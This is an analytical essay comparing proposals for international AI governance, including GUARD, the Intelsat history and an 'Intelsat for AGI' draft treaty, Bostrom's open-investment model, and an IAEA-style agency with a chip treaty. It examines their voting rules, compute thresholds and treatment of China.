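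The paper also includes CERN and the fusion experiment ITER as projects that control a technology by concentrating expensive equipment in one place. Neither is protected by a ban on competitors, and the United States ran its own large particle collider until 2011. The paper does not mention the Atomic Development Authority, which would have had such a ban.

### GUARD and the treaty around it

Miotti, one of MAGIC's three proposers, is the founder and executive director of ControlAI, a campaign group that published a much larger plan, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. The plan includes a joint laboratory called GUARD, but most of it concerns the rules around the laboratory. The podcast episode *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti* lists the plan's three phases as Safety, Stability and Flourishing. In the first, countries would immediately pass laws meant to prevent anyone from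 building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international institutions would be set up to stop rivalry between states from undoing those laws. Scientists would work towards powerful AI under human control only in the third.

MAGIC would have created the ban and the laboratory at about the same time. Under the later plan, the ban could take effect before a laboratory was ready, and it would continue to protect people if the laboratory failed. The ban would also cover more than the size of training runs. National regulators would license developers, forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems or escape their containment, and allow a system to be used only with an adequate safety case, a documented argument that it is safe. MAGIC would have required cloud providers only to refuse large training runs, while the later plan might also require them to shut down a running model in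 an emergency.

These additions address one of MAGIC's weaknesses, its dependence on a single number, but they are harder to define. ControlAI limits its rule on self-improvement to "found systems", those produced by mathematical optimisation rather than human programming. A reader of *A Narrow Path* on the forum LessWrong objected that this describes nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. Another reader argued that watching large data centres would not stop progress in algorithms. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence would restrict research itself to address that gap.

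One commenter described the plan as an international Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, and suggested that GUARD raise money by selling shares and subscriptions. This might win over companies and would make the laboratory less dependent on its members' budgets. But GUARD is supposed to wait for proof of safety, and its investors would lose money while it waited.

The national regulators may be the plan's weakest part. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique that looks at China, singles out the requirement that they have "adequate independence from political decision-making". It draws on cases from technology, finance and energy to argue that enforcement in China can fail for domestic political reasons. If that happened, the international laboratory would face a secret competitor in one of the two countries that matter most, despite the ban.

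*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes a narrower role for the joint laboratory. It suggests sorting AI systems into tiers by risk. Low-risk systems would need no international regulation, and riskier ones would need licences under common standards. Only the joint laboratory could develop and run very high-risk systems. Nobody, including the laboratory, could build systems that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed. Under MAGIC, by contrast, the laboratory would decide for itself when to stop.

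### "CERN for AI" usually means a laboratory without a ban

People often describe MAGIC and GUARD as a "CERN for AI", but the phrase predates both and usually refers to a milder proposal. According to Chatham House, CERN pools money and expertise for particle accelerators that no single European country could have built. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for an AI version to the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He wanted a large international project whose results everyone could use, whereas MAGIC would keep its most important results secret.

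The phrase "CERN for AI" had spread so widely that RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found no consistent view of what such a body would be for. It distinguishes five concepts and proposes to assess each with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that covers existing rivals, newcomers, substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers. Applied to a world laboratory, the tool shows that a working ban on outside development would remove the rivals, the newcomers and most of the substitutes. A CERN for AI without a ban would have to cope with all five forces, and it would buy its chips from suppliers that also serve its competitors.

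*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* offers a simpler division by purpose, and most of its versions could work without a ban.

| Version | Purpose | Need for an outside ban |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing | Computing power for any large AI research project | None |
| AI for Good | Clean energy, medicine and other public goods | None |
| AI Safety | Understanding and controlling AI | None, though the work could be too late if others race ahead |
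| Frontier AI | Training leading models safely and for shared benefit | Necessary if the aim is to end the race |

Even proposals for a joint laboratory to build frontier AI often don't make it the only developer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers", countries outside the two AI superpowers, build advanced AI together. It cites CERN and also Airbus, which succeeded by competing with Boeing. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* would give Europe an institution for trustworthy AI, with its own research teams and programme directors who fund outside groups. Both plans would add another developer, perhaps a more careful one, to those already competing.

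CERN is also a discouraging precedent for speed. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory in December 1949. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, counts almost four and a half years from that proposal until all twelve founding states had ratified the convention, even though they did not have to close any existing laboratories.

### What Hassabis has proposed in public

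The merger of leading laboratories that Altman reportedly calls the "Demis plan" is hard to find in Hassabis's own published statements. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* quotes him as saying, some years ago, "we'll need a CERN for AGI for international coordination on safety research". IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reports that he wants a CERN for AI safety. Both remarks concern safety research, a much narrower proposal than a single developer. In June 2025 he told a London audience that international cooperation was essential but looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025).

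*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis's detailed proposal of July 2026, calls for an American standards body rather than a joint laboratory (reported in Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The body would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which the US securities industry regulates itself under federal supervision. Companies would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, the models would have to pass the tests before companies could sell them in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis may still favour a merger in private, but three months before Altman reportedly endorsed one, he was publicly proposing a form of inspection that would let Google DeepMind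 keep building its own AI.

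## Intelsat and the proposal to copy it for AGI

The closest working example of an exclusive international developer is the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run one satellite network for the whole world. Its members shared the costs, profits and votes, and for more than a decade it had a near-monopoly on international satellite communication. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents Intelsat as a neglected precedent for building AGI, and Forethought has since drafted a treaty modelled on Intelsat.

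### Why the United States shared its satellites

In 1961 the Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, but the United States led in communications satellites. Two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how America could win. They suggested a Moon landing and a global satellite network. The network would bring American television and telephone links to developing countries whose support both superpowers wanted.

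The likely alternative was a private monopoly. AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, had told regulators in 1960 that it planned its own global satellite system. Its satellites would have orbited at medium altitude and moved across the sky, so AT&T would have needed many satellites and expensive ground stations to track them. AT&T also had little reason to serve poor countries, because most of the traffic ran between America and Europe. The government preferred satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which stay above the same point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.

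The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). COMSAT (1978) describes itself as a privately owned company with a mandate to establish a global system together with organisations in other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies held half its shares and the public held the other half.

The United States had made this commitment without consulting any foreign government. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc for better terms. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. It kept the talks away from the United Nations, where it expected developing countries to demand one vote each. The parties signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after the Act.

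### Sixty-one per cent of the votes

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, published in the UK Treaty Series in 1966, gave each member a quota based mainly on its expected share of international telephone traffic. Each member paid that percentage of the system's cost, owned that percentage of the satellites, and cast that percentage of the votes. The parties estimated the cost at $200 million. COMSAT held 61.0 per cent for the United States, Britain had 8.4, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 per cent, but the quotas in the treaty add up to exactly 100 with 61.0.

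Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could carry them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, the budget, the charges and the larger contracts, needed votes that exceeded the largest member's by at least 12.5 points. At the start that meant

61.0 + 12.5 = 73.5 per cent.

The other members together had only 39 per cent, so nothing could pass without the United States. But even with Canada, Australia and Japan, which had 8.5 per cent between them, the United States needed a European vote to reach 73.5. If the committee was deadlocked for 60 days over certain early decisions, such as a launch or a particular contract, the United States then needed only 8.5 points from other members. Those three countries held exactly that, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not stop it.

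Later members could receive at most 17 per cent in total, and everyone else's quota would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore not fall below 50.6 per cent (61.0 × 0.83). In practice the committee took most of its decisions unanimously.

COMSAT managed the system and awarded the engineering work to other companies by competitive tender. When bids were about equally good, it tried to distribute contracts among the members in proportion to their quotas. Members paid no royalties on inventions made under Intelsat contracts if they used them for Intelsat equipment. The agreement excluded rockets from this sharing, which made it easier for the United States to protect the monopoly.

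### Rockets as the bottleneck

The interim agreement's preamble called for a single global system, but none of its articles forbade a member to build another. The practical barrier was getting a satellite into orbit. In 1965 a presidential order, NSAM 338, prohibited launches of non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States, and the government reissued it in 1967. Western Europe had no suitable rocket of its own until Ariane in 1979. The Soviet Union had rockets and set up a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small, partly because most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic.

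Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. It reached global coverage in 1969, about two years later than the treaty had planned but in time for the broadcast of the Moon landing. Forethought reasonably calls this proof that several countries can build a strategically important commercial technology together. Intelsat is weaker evidence that countries can keep such a technology exclusive by agreement, because the United States controlled an input that its allies could not yet replace.

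Countries that disliked Intelsat's terms could also send much of their traffic by undersea cable. According to a table in the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout*, long undersea cables had a capacity of 2,006 circuits in 1965, compared with 240 for Intelsat. By 1982 the two were nearly level, at 44,509 and 42,253. The figures come from a report written for Orion, a company that hoped to compete with Intelsat, but they clearly show that Intelsat's monopoly covered only satellites, not all international communication. If one project had the only AGI, its customers would have no comparable substitute.

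### The bargain of 1973

The Europeans had accepted American dominance in 1964 partly because the arrangement was temporary. They expected their bargaining position to improve as their technology did. The interim agreement's goal was to have permanent terms in force by January 1970, but negotiations began only in 1969, and the new treaty did not take effect until 12 February 1973.

The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) kept ownership tied to use, so a member with a tenth of the traffic would generally hold a tenth of the investment. But it capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system, and gave each state one vote in a new assembly. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979. The United States had expected to lose influence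 at this stage. It had mainly wanted to control the early choices, especially the type of satellite, and it had already made them.

The economist Marcellus Snow considers the question of rival systems easily the most controversial issue in the renegotiation. Members had accepted Intelsat's exclusive position when serious competition was remote, but by the late 1960s governments were planning national and regional satellites. Under the resulting Article XIV(d), a member that wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat first. The new system had to be technically compatible with Intelsat's and avoid causing it "significant economic harm".

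Snow describes the article as a prohibition, while Forethought describes it as a procedure for setting up separate systems. Forethought's description fits what happened better, since Intelsat cleared several systems case by case. By the mid-1980s, Intelsat still had no numerical test for significant harm. A ban on AI training above a stated number of FLOP would at least avoid that uncertainty.

### Competition and privatisation

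Canada launched its first domestic communications satellite in 1972, and American companies followed in 1974. Europe's regional organisation, Eutelsat, began operating in 1982. These systems took traffic from Intelsat, but Intelsat kept the busiest international routes. Roughly half its traffic began or ended in the United States, according to the Cato Institute, and only those routes had enough traffic to attract much investment from a competitor.

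American companies applied to enter that market in 1983. *The New Cable-TV Act*, a column from the time, describes how Intelsat campaigned against them in Washington and encouraged its other members to block new systems under Article XIV(d). President Reagan nevertheless declared on 28 November 1984 that separate international systems were in the national interest. To protect Intelsat's telephone business, the government initially kept the newcomers out of ordinary public telephone service and required each to find a foreign partner. The column expressed doubt that many foreign authorities would agree. But PanAmSat launched the first private transoceanic satellite in 1988, and it eventually served more than 70 countries.

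The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable also opened in 1988, and in the 1990s these cables took over Intelsat's telephone traffic between fixed points. By the mid-1990s, thirteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had domestic satellite systems.

Intelsat's own rules made competition especially damaging. It had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service, so the profitable Atlantic routes helped to pay for links to poor countries. A private company could serve the Atlantic and ignore the rest. When Intelsat cut its prices to compete, it had to cut them everywhere, so poor countries got cheaper service even though no competitor served them. After the Cold War ended, the United States also had much less interest in winning those countries over. Intelsat moved five satellites to a new Dutch company in 1998, and its members privatised the organisation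 in 2001.

Intelsat's monopoly ended when it did because the United States stopped protecting it. Washington had supported a single system while it served American foreign policy, but that policy came to matter less and American companies wanted to compete. New rockets and cables would probably have ended the monopoly eventually. A second satellite network posed no danger, so members could give up the monopoly without much harm. The members of an exclusive AI project would have to resist the same commercial pressure for as long as a second developer remained dangerous.

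### Nine founders

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a plan called "Intelsat for AGI" on this history and includes a draft treaty in plain English. Its definition of AGI is stricter than some because it also requires the AI to be cheaper than human workers at any level of expertise. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when a system had met this definition.

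The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other governments could join by buying equity and accepting the rules. Large companies and other private investors could join on the same terms, but without votes. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, because its absence might make it easier for China to join. This has a precedent in Intelsat, which the government in Taipei left in December 1976 and the People's Republic of China joined the following August.

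The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, much as Intelsat bought its satellites from contractors. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies could otherwise afford, aiming to get far enough ahead that it could later slow down without being overtaken. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks more control over its development is worth it. The risk is that members may not be willing to slow down later, when the commercial rewards would be much larger.

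The AGI project would also be far more expensive than Intelsat, whose founders planned for $200 million in total. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If members paid in proportion to their equity, the American share of one such run would be $520 billion, and the other founders would owe $150 billion between them.

### A limit of 10^27 FLOP

Members would agree not to train models above 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval. They would also accept oversight to verify that any such model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improved.

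This limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. Reaching it in 90 days would take about 320,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed, so inspectors would be looking for far larger installations. But companies could legally train models using about fifty times as much computing power as outside estimates for GPT-4, without permission. The ban is also narrower in purpose. A paper in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that a joint project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research itself, and encourage others, such as forecasting. Such a rule would keep more of the industry on the project's side, but inspectors would again have to assess what a model could do, which a ban based on computing power alone was meant to avoid.

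Countries that did not join could be "in good standing" if they verifiably stayed below the limit and committed no cyberattacks or other aggression against members. They would receive a small share of the equity, access to some of the project's models over the internet, and the right to trade in products made with AI. Members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Non-members that were not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

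| | Founder or other member state | Non-member in good standing | Country not in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^27 FLOP | With approval and oversight | With approval | Leads to exclusion |
| Profits | In proportion to investment | A share of the reserved 10 per cent | None |
| Frontier chips | Can buy them | Not promised | Not promised |
| Trade in AI products | Yes | Yes | No |

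The row on chips may matter most. Under the draft treaty, only members could buy chips at least as good as the H100, so a country that obeyed the rules without joining could rent the project's AI but might not be able to build much of its own. This would support the ban, but it would also leave countries in good standing dependent on the project. The project could withdraw access to its models, whereas Intelsat could not take back a cable or a ground station.

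### How the United States could pass the threshold alone

Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other eight founders 15 per cent in total, and countries in good standing 10 per cent. Non-founding members could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. In the draft treaty, these include which company to hire, what limits to set on the values and loyalties the AI is trained to have, when to deploy a model or publish its weights, which countries are in good standing, and whether to amend the treaty.

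If every share carried a vote, the United States could block any major decision, because all the others together would have only 48 per cent. To pass one, it would need

66.7 − 52 = 14.7 points

from someone else. The other eight founders' 15 points would just be enough if they all agreed. But the buyers' 23 points would do as well, so the United States could also pass a major decision against the wishes of every other founder. The other founders and the countries in good standing could not prevent this even if they voted together, since their combined 25 per cent is less than a third.

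The picture gets worse for the allies if some equity has no votes. Companies may buy shares but may not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes, and the American share of those votes would be

52 ÷ 77 = 67.5 per cent.

The United States would then pass the two-thirds threshold alone. The same thing could happen on the project's first day, because the 23 per cent goes on sale in stages and might all be unsold at the start. The founders and countries in good standing would again hold the only 77 votes, and the United States could pass the threshold alone until other governments bought more than one percentage point of equity.

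The draft is also unclear about whether the 10 per cent carries votes. It gives votes in proportion to equity, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which countries in good standing would not have. The next table includes both readings.

| Who owns the 23 per cent | American share if good-standing equity votes | American share if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 52 per cent | 52 ÷ 90 = 57.8 per cent |
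| Companies, or nobody yet | 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5 per cent | 52 ÷ 67 = 77.6 per cent |

In Forethought's summary of the plan, a major decision needs two-thirds of the vote share and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the vote share. It also treats amendments as major decisions, so with 67.5 per cent of the vote share, the United States could rewrite the treaty by itself.

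Restoring the founders' rule would fix the problem, and so would the 1964 formula. That formula required a margin above the largest member's vote rather than a fixed percentage of the total, so no member could act alone, however many of the other shares lost their votes.

Some of the smaller founders might not get a board seat, because only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have one. The eight founders would share 15 per cent, an average of 1.9 per cent each. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get roughly 0.2 per cent and no seat. The Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, would be close to the threshold. In the interim Intelsat, members with less than 1.5 per cent could combine their quotas and share a representative, but the new draft does not provide for this.

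### Would Washington agree?

The terms favour the United States because it could build AGI without a treaty. Forethought expects it to join anyway to get help with the cost, foreign researchers, and a secure supply of chips. Allies could also press it to join by threatening to withhold chips or chipmaking machines, close their markets, or start a joint project of their own. Forethought concedes that many of these threats seem unlikely today but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and might leave them powerless.

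The allies have more leverage now than in 1964, when American satellites hardly depended on foreign technology. But the United States had reasons to share then that it may not have now. It wanted a propaganda victory among developing countries, and it needed foreign consent for radio frequencies and ground stations. A company can sell access to an AI model over the internet without first persuading each customer's government to build anything.

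The United States gave up its majority in 1973 under terms it had accepted nine years earlier. The new draft similarly promises permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Forethought points out that the United States might be less willing to make such a concession if its dominance was going to grow. In 1973, Europe's improving technology had made it natural to negotiate new terms. A country that had controlled AGI for five years might no longer need anything from its partners, so the allies would be wiser to settle the permanent terms before development began.

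### Concentration of power

A project with the only AGI could become the most powerful organisation in the world. Forethought itself raises the possibility that the project would become a de facto world government. Whoever controlled it might no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who have often limited what rulers could do. Competing companies would be less safe in other ways, but each would have some reason to expose or resist abuses by the others.

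Forethought lists this danger among the main reasons to hesitate over the plan, but replies that the project should be compared with what would happen otherwise. If the alternative is a secret American government project, giving eight allies some power over deployment and the AI's loyalties is an improvement. The leaders of several democracies are also less likely to all want a dictatorship than a single leader is to want one. The draft would forbid an AI loyal to a single country or person, and the plan would spread the data centres across the founders' territory, with kill switches that each founder's leaders could use.

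This is a good answer for someone who expects governments to take over AI development anyway. It is much less persuasive for someone who expects regulated companies to keep competing, because the plan would then create the concentration it is meant to limit. Even if governments would take over anyway, they also hold the votes, so a president who had escaped the control of Congress and the courts would still cast the American 52 per cent. Under the draft treaty's rules, that might be enough to decide everything. The checks would then depend on the other founders being able to use the kill switches against the United States, their most powerful ally.

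### Bureaucracy

Nine governments might also run a laboratory badly. Disputes over contracts and appointments could delay safety work or let an outsider catch up, and a larger circle of officials would give spies more targets. To address this, Forethought's series proposes giving other countries a real say over only a few decisions and leaving daily management to the United States. Intelsat's early history supports this approach. Its members left management to COMSAT, agreed on most questions, and had a working satellite within a year of signing.

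The same answer weakens the reply about power, though. The draft's list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model but not when to begin, continue or stop training one. The allies would help set a general safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote, but the United States could decide alone to continue training in a case the policy did not cover. If the main purpose of a monopoly is to gain time for a pause, the decision to pause seems too important to treat as routine.

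### China outside

China could join by buying equity, but it would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes that Washington would refuse. If it stayed out and remained in good standing, its share of the reserved equity would be small. Half of the 10 per cent would go to countries equally and half by population. About 17 per cent of the world's people live in China, so it would receive

0.17 × 5 per cent + a few hundredths ≈ 0.9 per cent.

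In exchange, a government that joined would have to stop training the largest models and let others verify that it had. A government with leading AI companies is unlikely to find this attractive, particularly since the United States could block its readmission if it lost its good standing.

Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to a race or even a conflict. It defends the choice as more feasible, since a United Nations project would take longer to negotiate and could stall in the Security Council. The promises to outsiders are meant to make cheating less tempting. They are better than nothing, but Intelsat did not need the Soviet Union to succeed and Intersputnik did it little harm, whereas an exclusive AI project with a capable rival outside would fail at its central task. An agreement with China on the 10^27 limit would do more to prevent that failure than the membership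 of several founders.

### Bostrom's alternative: sell shares to the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests a simpler way to share ownership. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, funds and governments everywhere could buy their shares. He calls this "basically the status quo", since several large AI developers and chip companies already sell shares to the public. He offers it as an option for comparison, without great conviction.

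In one version, a single American company would dominate, and each country could hold up to perhaps 20 per cent of it. Some shares might carry one vote and others ten or a thousand, with the high-vote shares reserved for founders or for countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Governments could help the company buy its competitors, and the United States would promise not to nationalise it. In the other version, several companies would continue to compete.

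Bostrom sees three advantages in a company with shareholders around the world over an Intelsat for AGI. Company law and property rights already exist, so the company would not have to wait for a treaty. Private investors would supply much of the money. Rich and influential people in many countries, including rivals of the United States, would own shares and oppose any attempt to seize the company. He grants that governments might find an official partnership more legitimate, and that they would prefer one in which their profits were free of American tax.

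He also argues that his model is less unequal than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the global coefficient would be about 0.96. For share ownership worldwide, it is probably between 0.90 and 0.92. The difference is modest and concerns ownership more than control. A handful of people could make the decisions if they held shares with a thousand votes each, and most of humanity owns too little to buy any influence.

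*Open Global Investment comparisons and criticisms* sorts the objections into three groups: the model won't work, it won't do enough, or it will have bad side effects. The first seems the most serious. The model depends on the host government respecting property rights when that property becomes decisive for national security. Iran's experience with Eurodif shows how little a foreign shareholding can be worth when the host state objects to the shareholder. Bostrom suggests keeping some data centres and model weights abroad to make seizure less rewarding, which would add some of the treaty's safeguards.

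Bostrom acknowledges that open ownership would not stop anyone from building a competing AGI, and says the same is true of the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat models. Any of them would need separate measures to become a monopoly. For his single company, the United States could refuse licences to all other developers and press foreign governments to do the same. China might accept such a ban more readily for a joint intergovernmental project than for an American corporation, even one in which it could invest on equal terms. Bostrom defends his model by arguing that critics should compare it with realistic alternatives, such as a national crash programme or no plan at all, and that it only has to last until people find something better.

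## Proposals for an IAEA for AI

An inspecting agency does not need to own any AI, so its members can avoid most of the arguments over votes and profits that complicate an "Intelsat for AGI". OpenAI's post of May 2023 made the best-known early case for such an agency. Academics, governments, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General backed similar ideas that year, but nobody had worked out a detailed plan, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge wrote that paper in 2024 to supply one. His plan is unusual in combining inspection with a joint project that could become the only frontier developer.

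### Who would inspect whom

Belfield's agency, like the IAEA, would check individual companies and data centres. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would instead certify whole jurisdictions, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments' oversight of their airlines. Each government would inspect its own developers, and the organisation would judge whether those inspections were adequate. Governments would find this easier to accept, but a government that depends on one or two leading companies has a reason to inspect them leniently.

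By 2026 some heads of AI companies were proposing American bodies. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, similar to the one that certifies aircraft. The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July would start with voluntary tests. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the laboratories would pay for it, independent experts would hold most of its board seats, and its rules would also cover foreign models. Hassabis did not explain how it would get Chinese developers to submit their models. The body could keep an untested model off the American market, but the developer could still train it and sell it elsewhere.

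| Proposed body | Inspection or audit | Licences | Chip tracking | Halting a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's international authority (2023) | Both | None for projects below the threshold | Tracking of computing power and energy use | Could restrict deployment |
| Belfield's agency and chip treaty | Both, with site visits last | National regulators approve training and release | Registry of advanced chips | National regulators, or remotely through the chips |
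| Hassabis's standards body (2026) | Tests before release | Later, a pass for the American market | Not in the reported plan | Could keep it off the American market |

Governments may be able to halt a model at home without an international agency. TechCentral writes that Washington showed it could switch off the most powerful models overnight when Anthropic's Fable 5 was shut down, about a month before Hassabis's proposal. It can't do this to models that run in other countries, where an international agency would matter most.

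### National rules first, site visits last

Belfield's proposal begins with national regulation. A company would tell its government before starting a training run above 10^26 FLOP. Later it would also need to submit a safety case, and eventually to get approval. Data centres would report how customers used large numbers of chips, and independent testers would examine the model during and after training. The regulator would then decide whether the company could release the model.

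An International AI Agency would align these national rules, check that countries applied them, and help spread the benefits of AI. Belfield expects it to grow out of the AI summits and the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Its staff would start by checking whether companies had published what they had promised, then move on to remote monitoring and later to data centre visits. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might open only a few randomly chosen racks and look for signs of tampering with the monitoring hardware.

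This order makes the plan easier to start but leaves the most valuable checks until the end. Belfield thinks the institutions may take years or decades to build, and notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to settle its model agreement on inspections. Hassabis said in July 2026 that AGI was probably only a few years away. If he is right, companies could build it before the agency starts inspecting data centres.

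The agency would both promote AI and inspect it, a dual role Belfield takes from the IAEA. Promotion gives poorer countries a reason to admit inspectors, but it could also make the agency slow to call AI dangerous. The US Congress broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

### A treaty on chips

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, to give the inspectors' findings consequences. Article III of the NPT allows members to export nuclear material and equipment only under IAEA safeguards. Likewise, members of the chip agreement would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries the agency had found compliant.

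Chip suppliers could enforce this more easily than nuclear exporters can. Belfield reports that each of the dual-use goods on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A registry of chips could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Advanced AI chips are less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips, so the rules would not affect most of the electronics trade. The chips also go out of date within a few years, which limits what a country can gain by stockpiling them.

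Future chips could enforce the rules themselves. Some might slow down or stop unless an outside party kept renewing a digital certificate, while others might begin a large training run only after several parties had approved it. This would improve on nuclear safeguards, since an IAEA inspector can report a centrifuge but cannot turn it off. It would take years to have much effect, though, because nobody can add these features to the millions of chips already in use.

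### One chip generation ahead

The last of Belfield's four institutions is a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies to train frontier models. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which an American contractor leads and allies share the cost. The partnership's computing clusters would probably all be in the United States. He thinks the allies are unlikely to get formal votes, but expects Washington to consult them before deciding.

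The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance and use them for a pilot project. If the pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Once the partnership had secured the following generation, it would pass the older chips on to companies in member countries. Those companies could still train models, but only on older hardware, so their models would be smaller. Controlling the chip supply would make the partnership nearly exclusive, as American control of rockets did for Intelsat, though Belfield stresses that the plan would not ban private frontier development.

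This kind of exclusivity is a head start. Belfield expects a new generation of frontier models every year or two, so outsiders would get the partnership's old chips after about that long and could then repeat much of what it had done with them. If a model is dangerous at one generation, the delay only postpones the problem, so the inspecting agency would still have to monitor the companies that received the older chips as well as the partnership. MAGIC's ban, by contrast, would not relax just because the laboratory had moved on to bigger models.

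Belfield ranks the partnership against a purely private effort and a purely national one on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. The ranks add up to 10 for the partnership and 16 for each of the others (lower is better). That total is misleading, because the partnership's advantages on the six qualities other than feasibility depend on governments and companies agreeing to take part.

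China would be outside the partnership and, most likely, the agency too. Belfield's reasons are the risk of espionage, American export controls and general hostility between the two governments. This is his plan's biggest departure from the IAEA, which had the Soviet Union as a founding member. Inspectors could visit America's allies but not its main rival, whose laboratories worry Washington far more. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. An agreement that denies China the best chips and gives them to an American-led project would be fully open to that objection. Belfield replies that export controls already keep China from those chips, and that the Secure Chips Agreement would at least offer a way to regain access.

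### Do the replies to the critics hold up?

Critics of the IAEA analogy overstate how much agreement the agency needed. They argue that governments agreed about nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. But when the IAEA opened, the superpowers were still building bombs as fast as they could, and its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The stricter NPT came later and, according to Boudreaux, became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. On AI, Belfield answers the critics that the leading states broadly accept that frontier models could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will supply the missing evidence.

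Belfield's answer is weak on this point. Tests can show that a model helps its user to make a biological weapon, but they cannot establish how much of its lead a government should give up in response. People who accept the evidence also disagree on the remedy. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from wide access to AI rather than from technological barriers, according to TechCentral. Belfield's answer works for countries that already trust each other, but much less well for the United States and China.

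A second criticism is that inspectors can weigh uranium but not software. Belfield concedes this for the finished model but not for training, which takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. He cites a possible training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 that would use 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. No government could easily hide that. But companies would come under his rules at 10^26 FLOP, and a run of that size needs only

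10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 H100s

for 90 days. At 700 watts each, the chips would draw about 23 megawatts, roughly a two-hundredth of the power in his example. That is still a substantial building, but a country has many substantial buildings.

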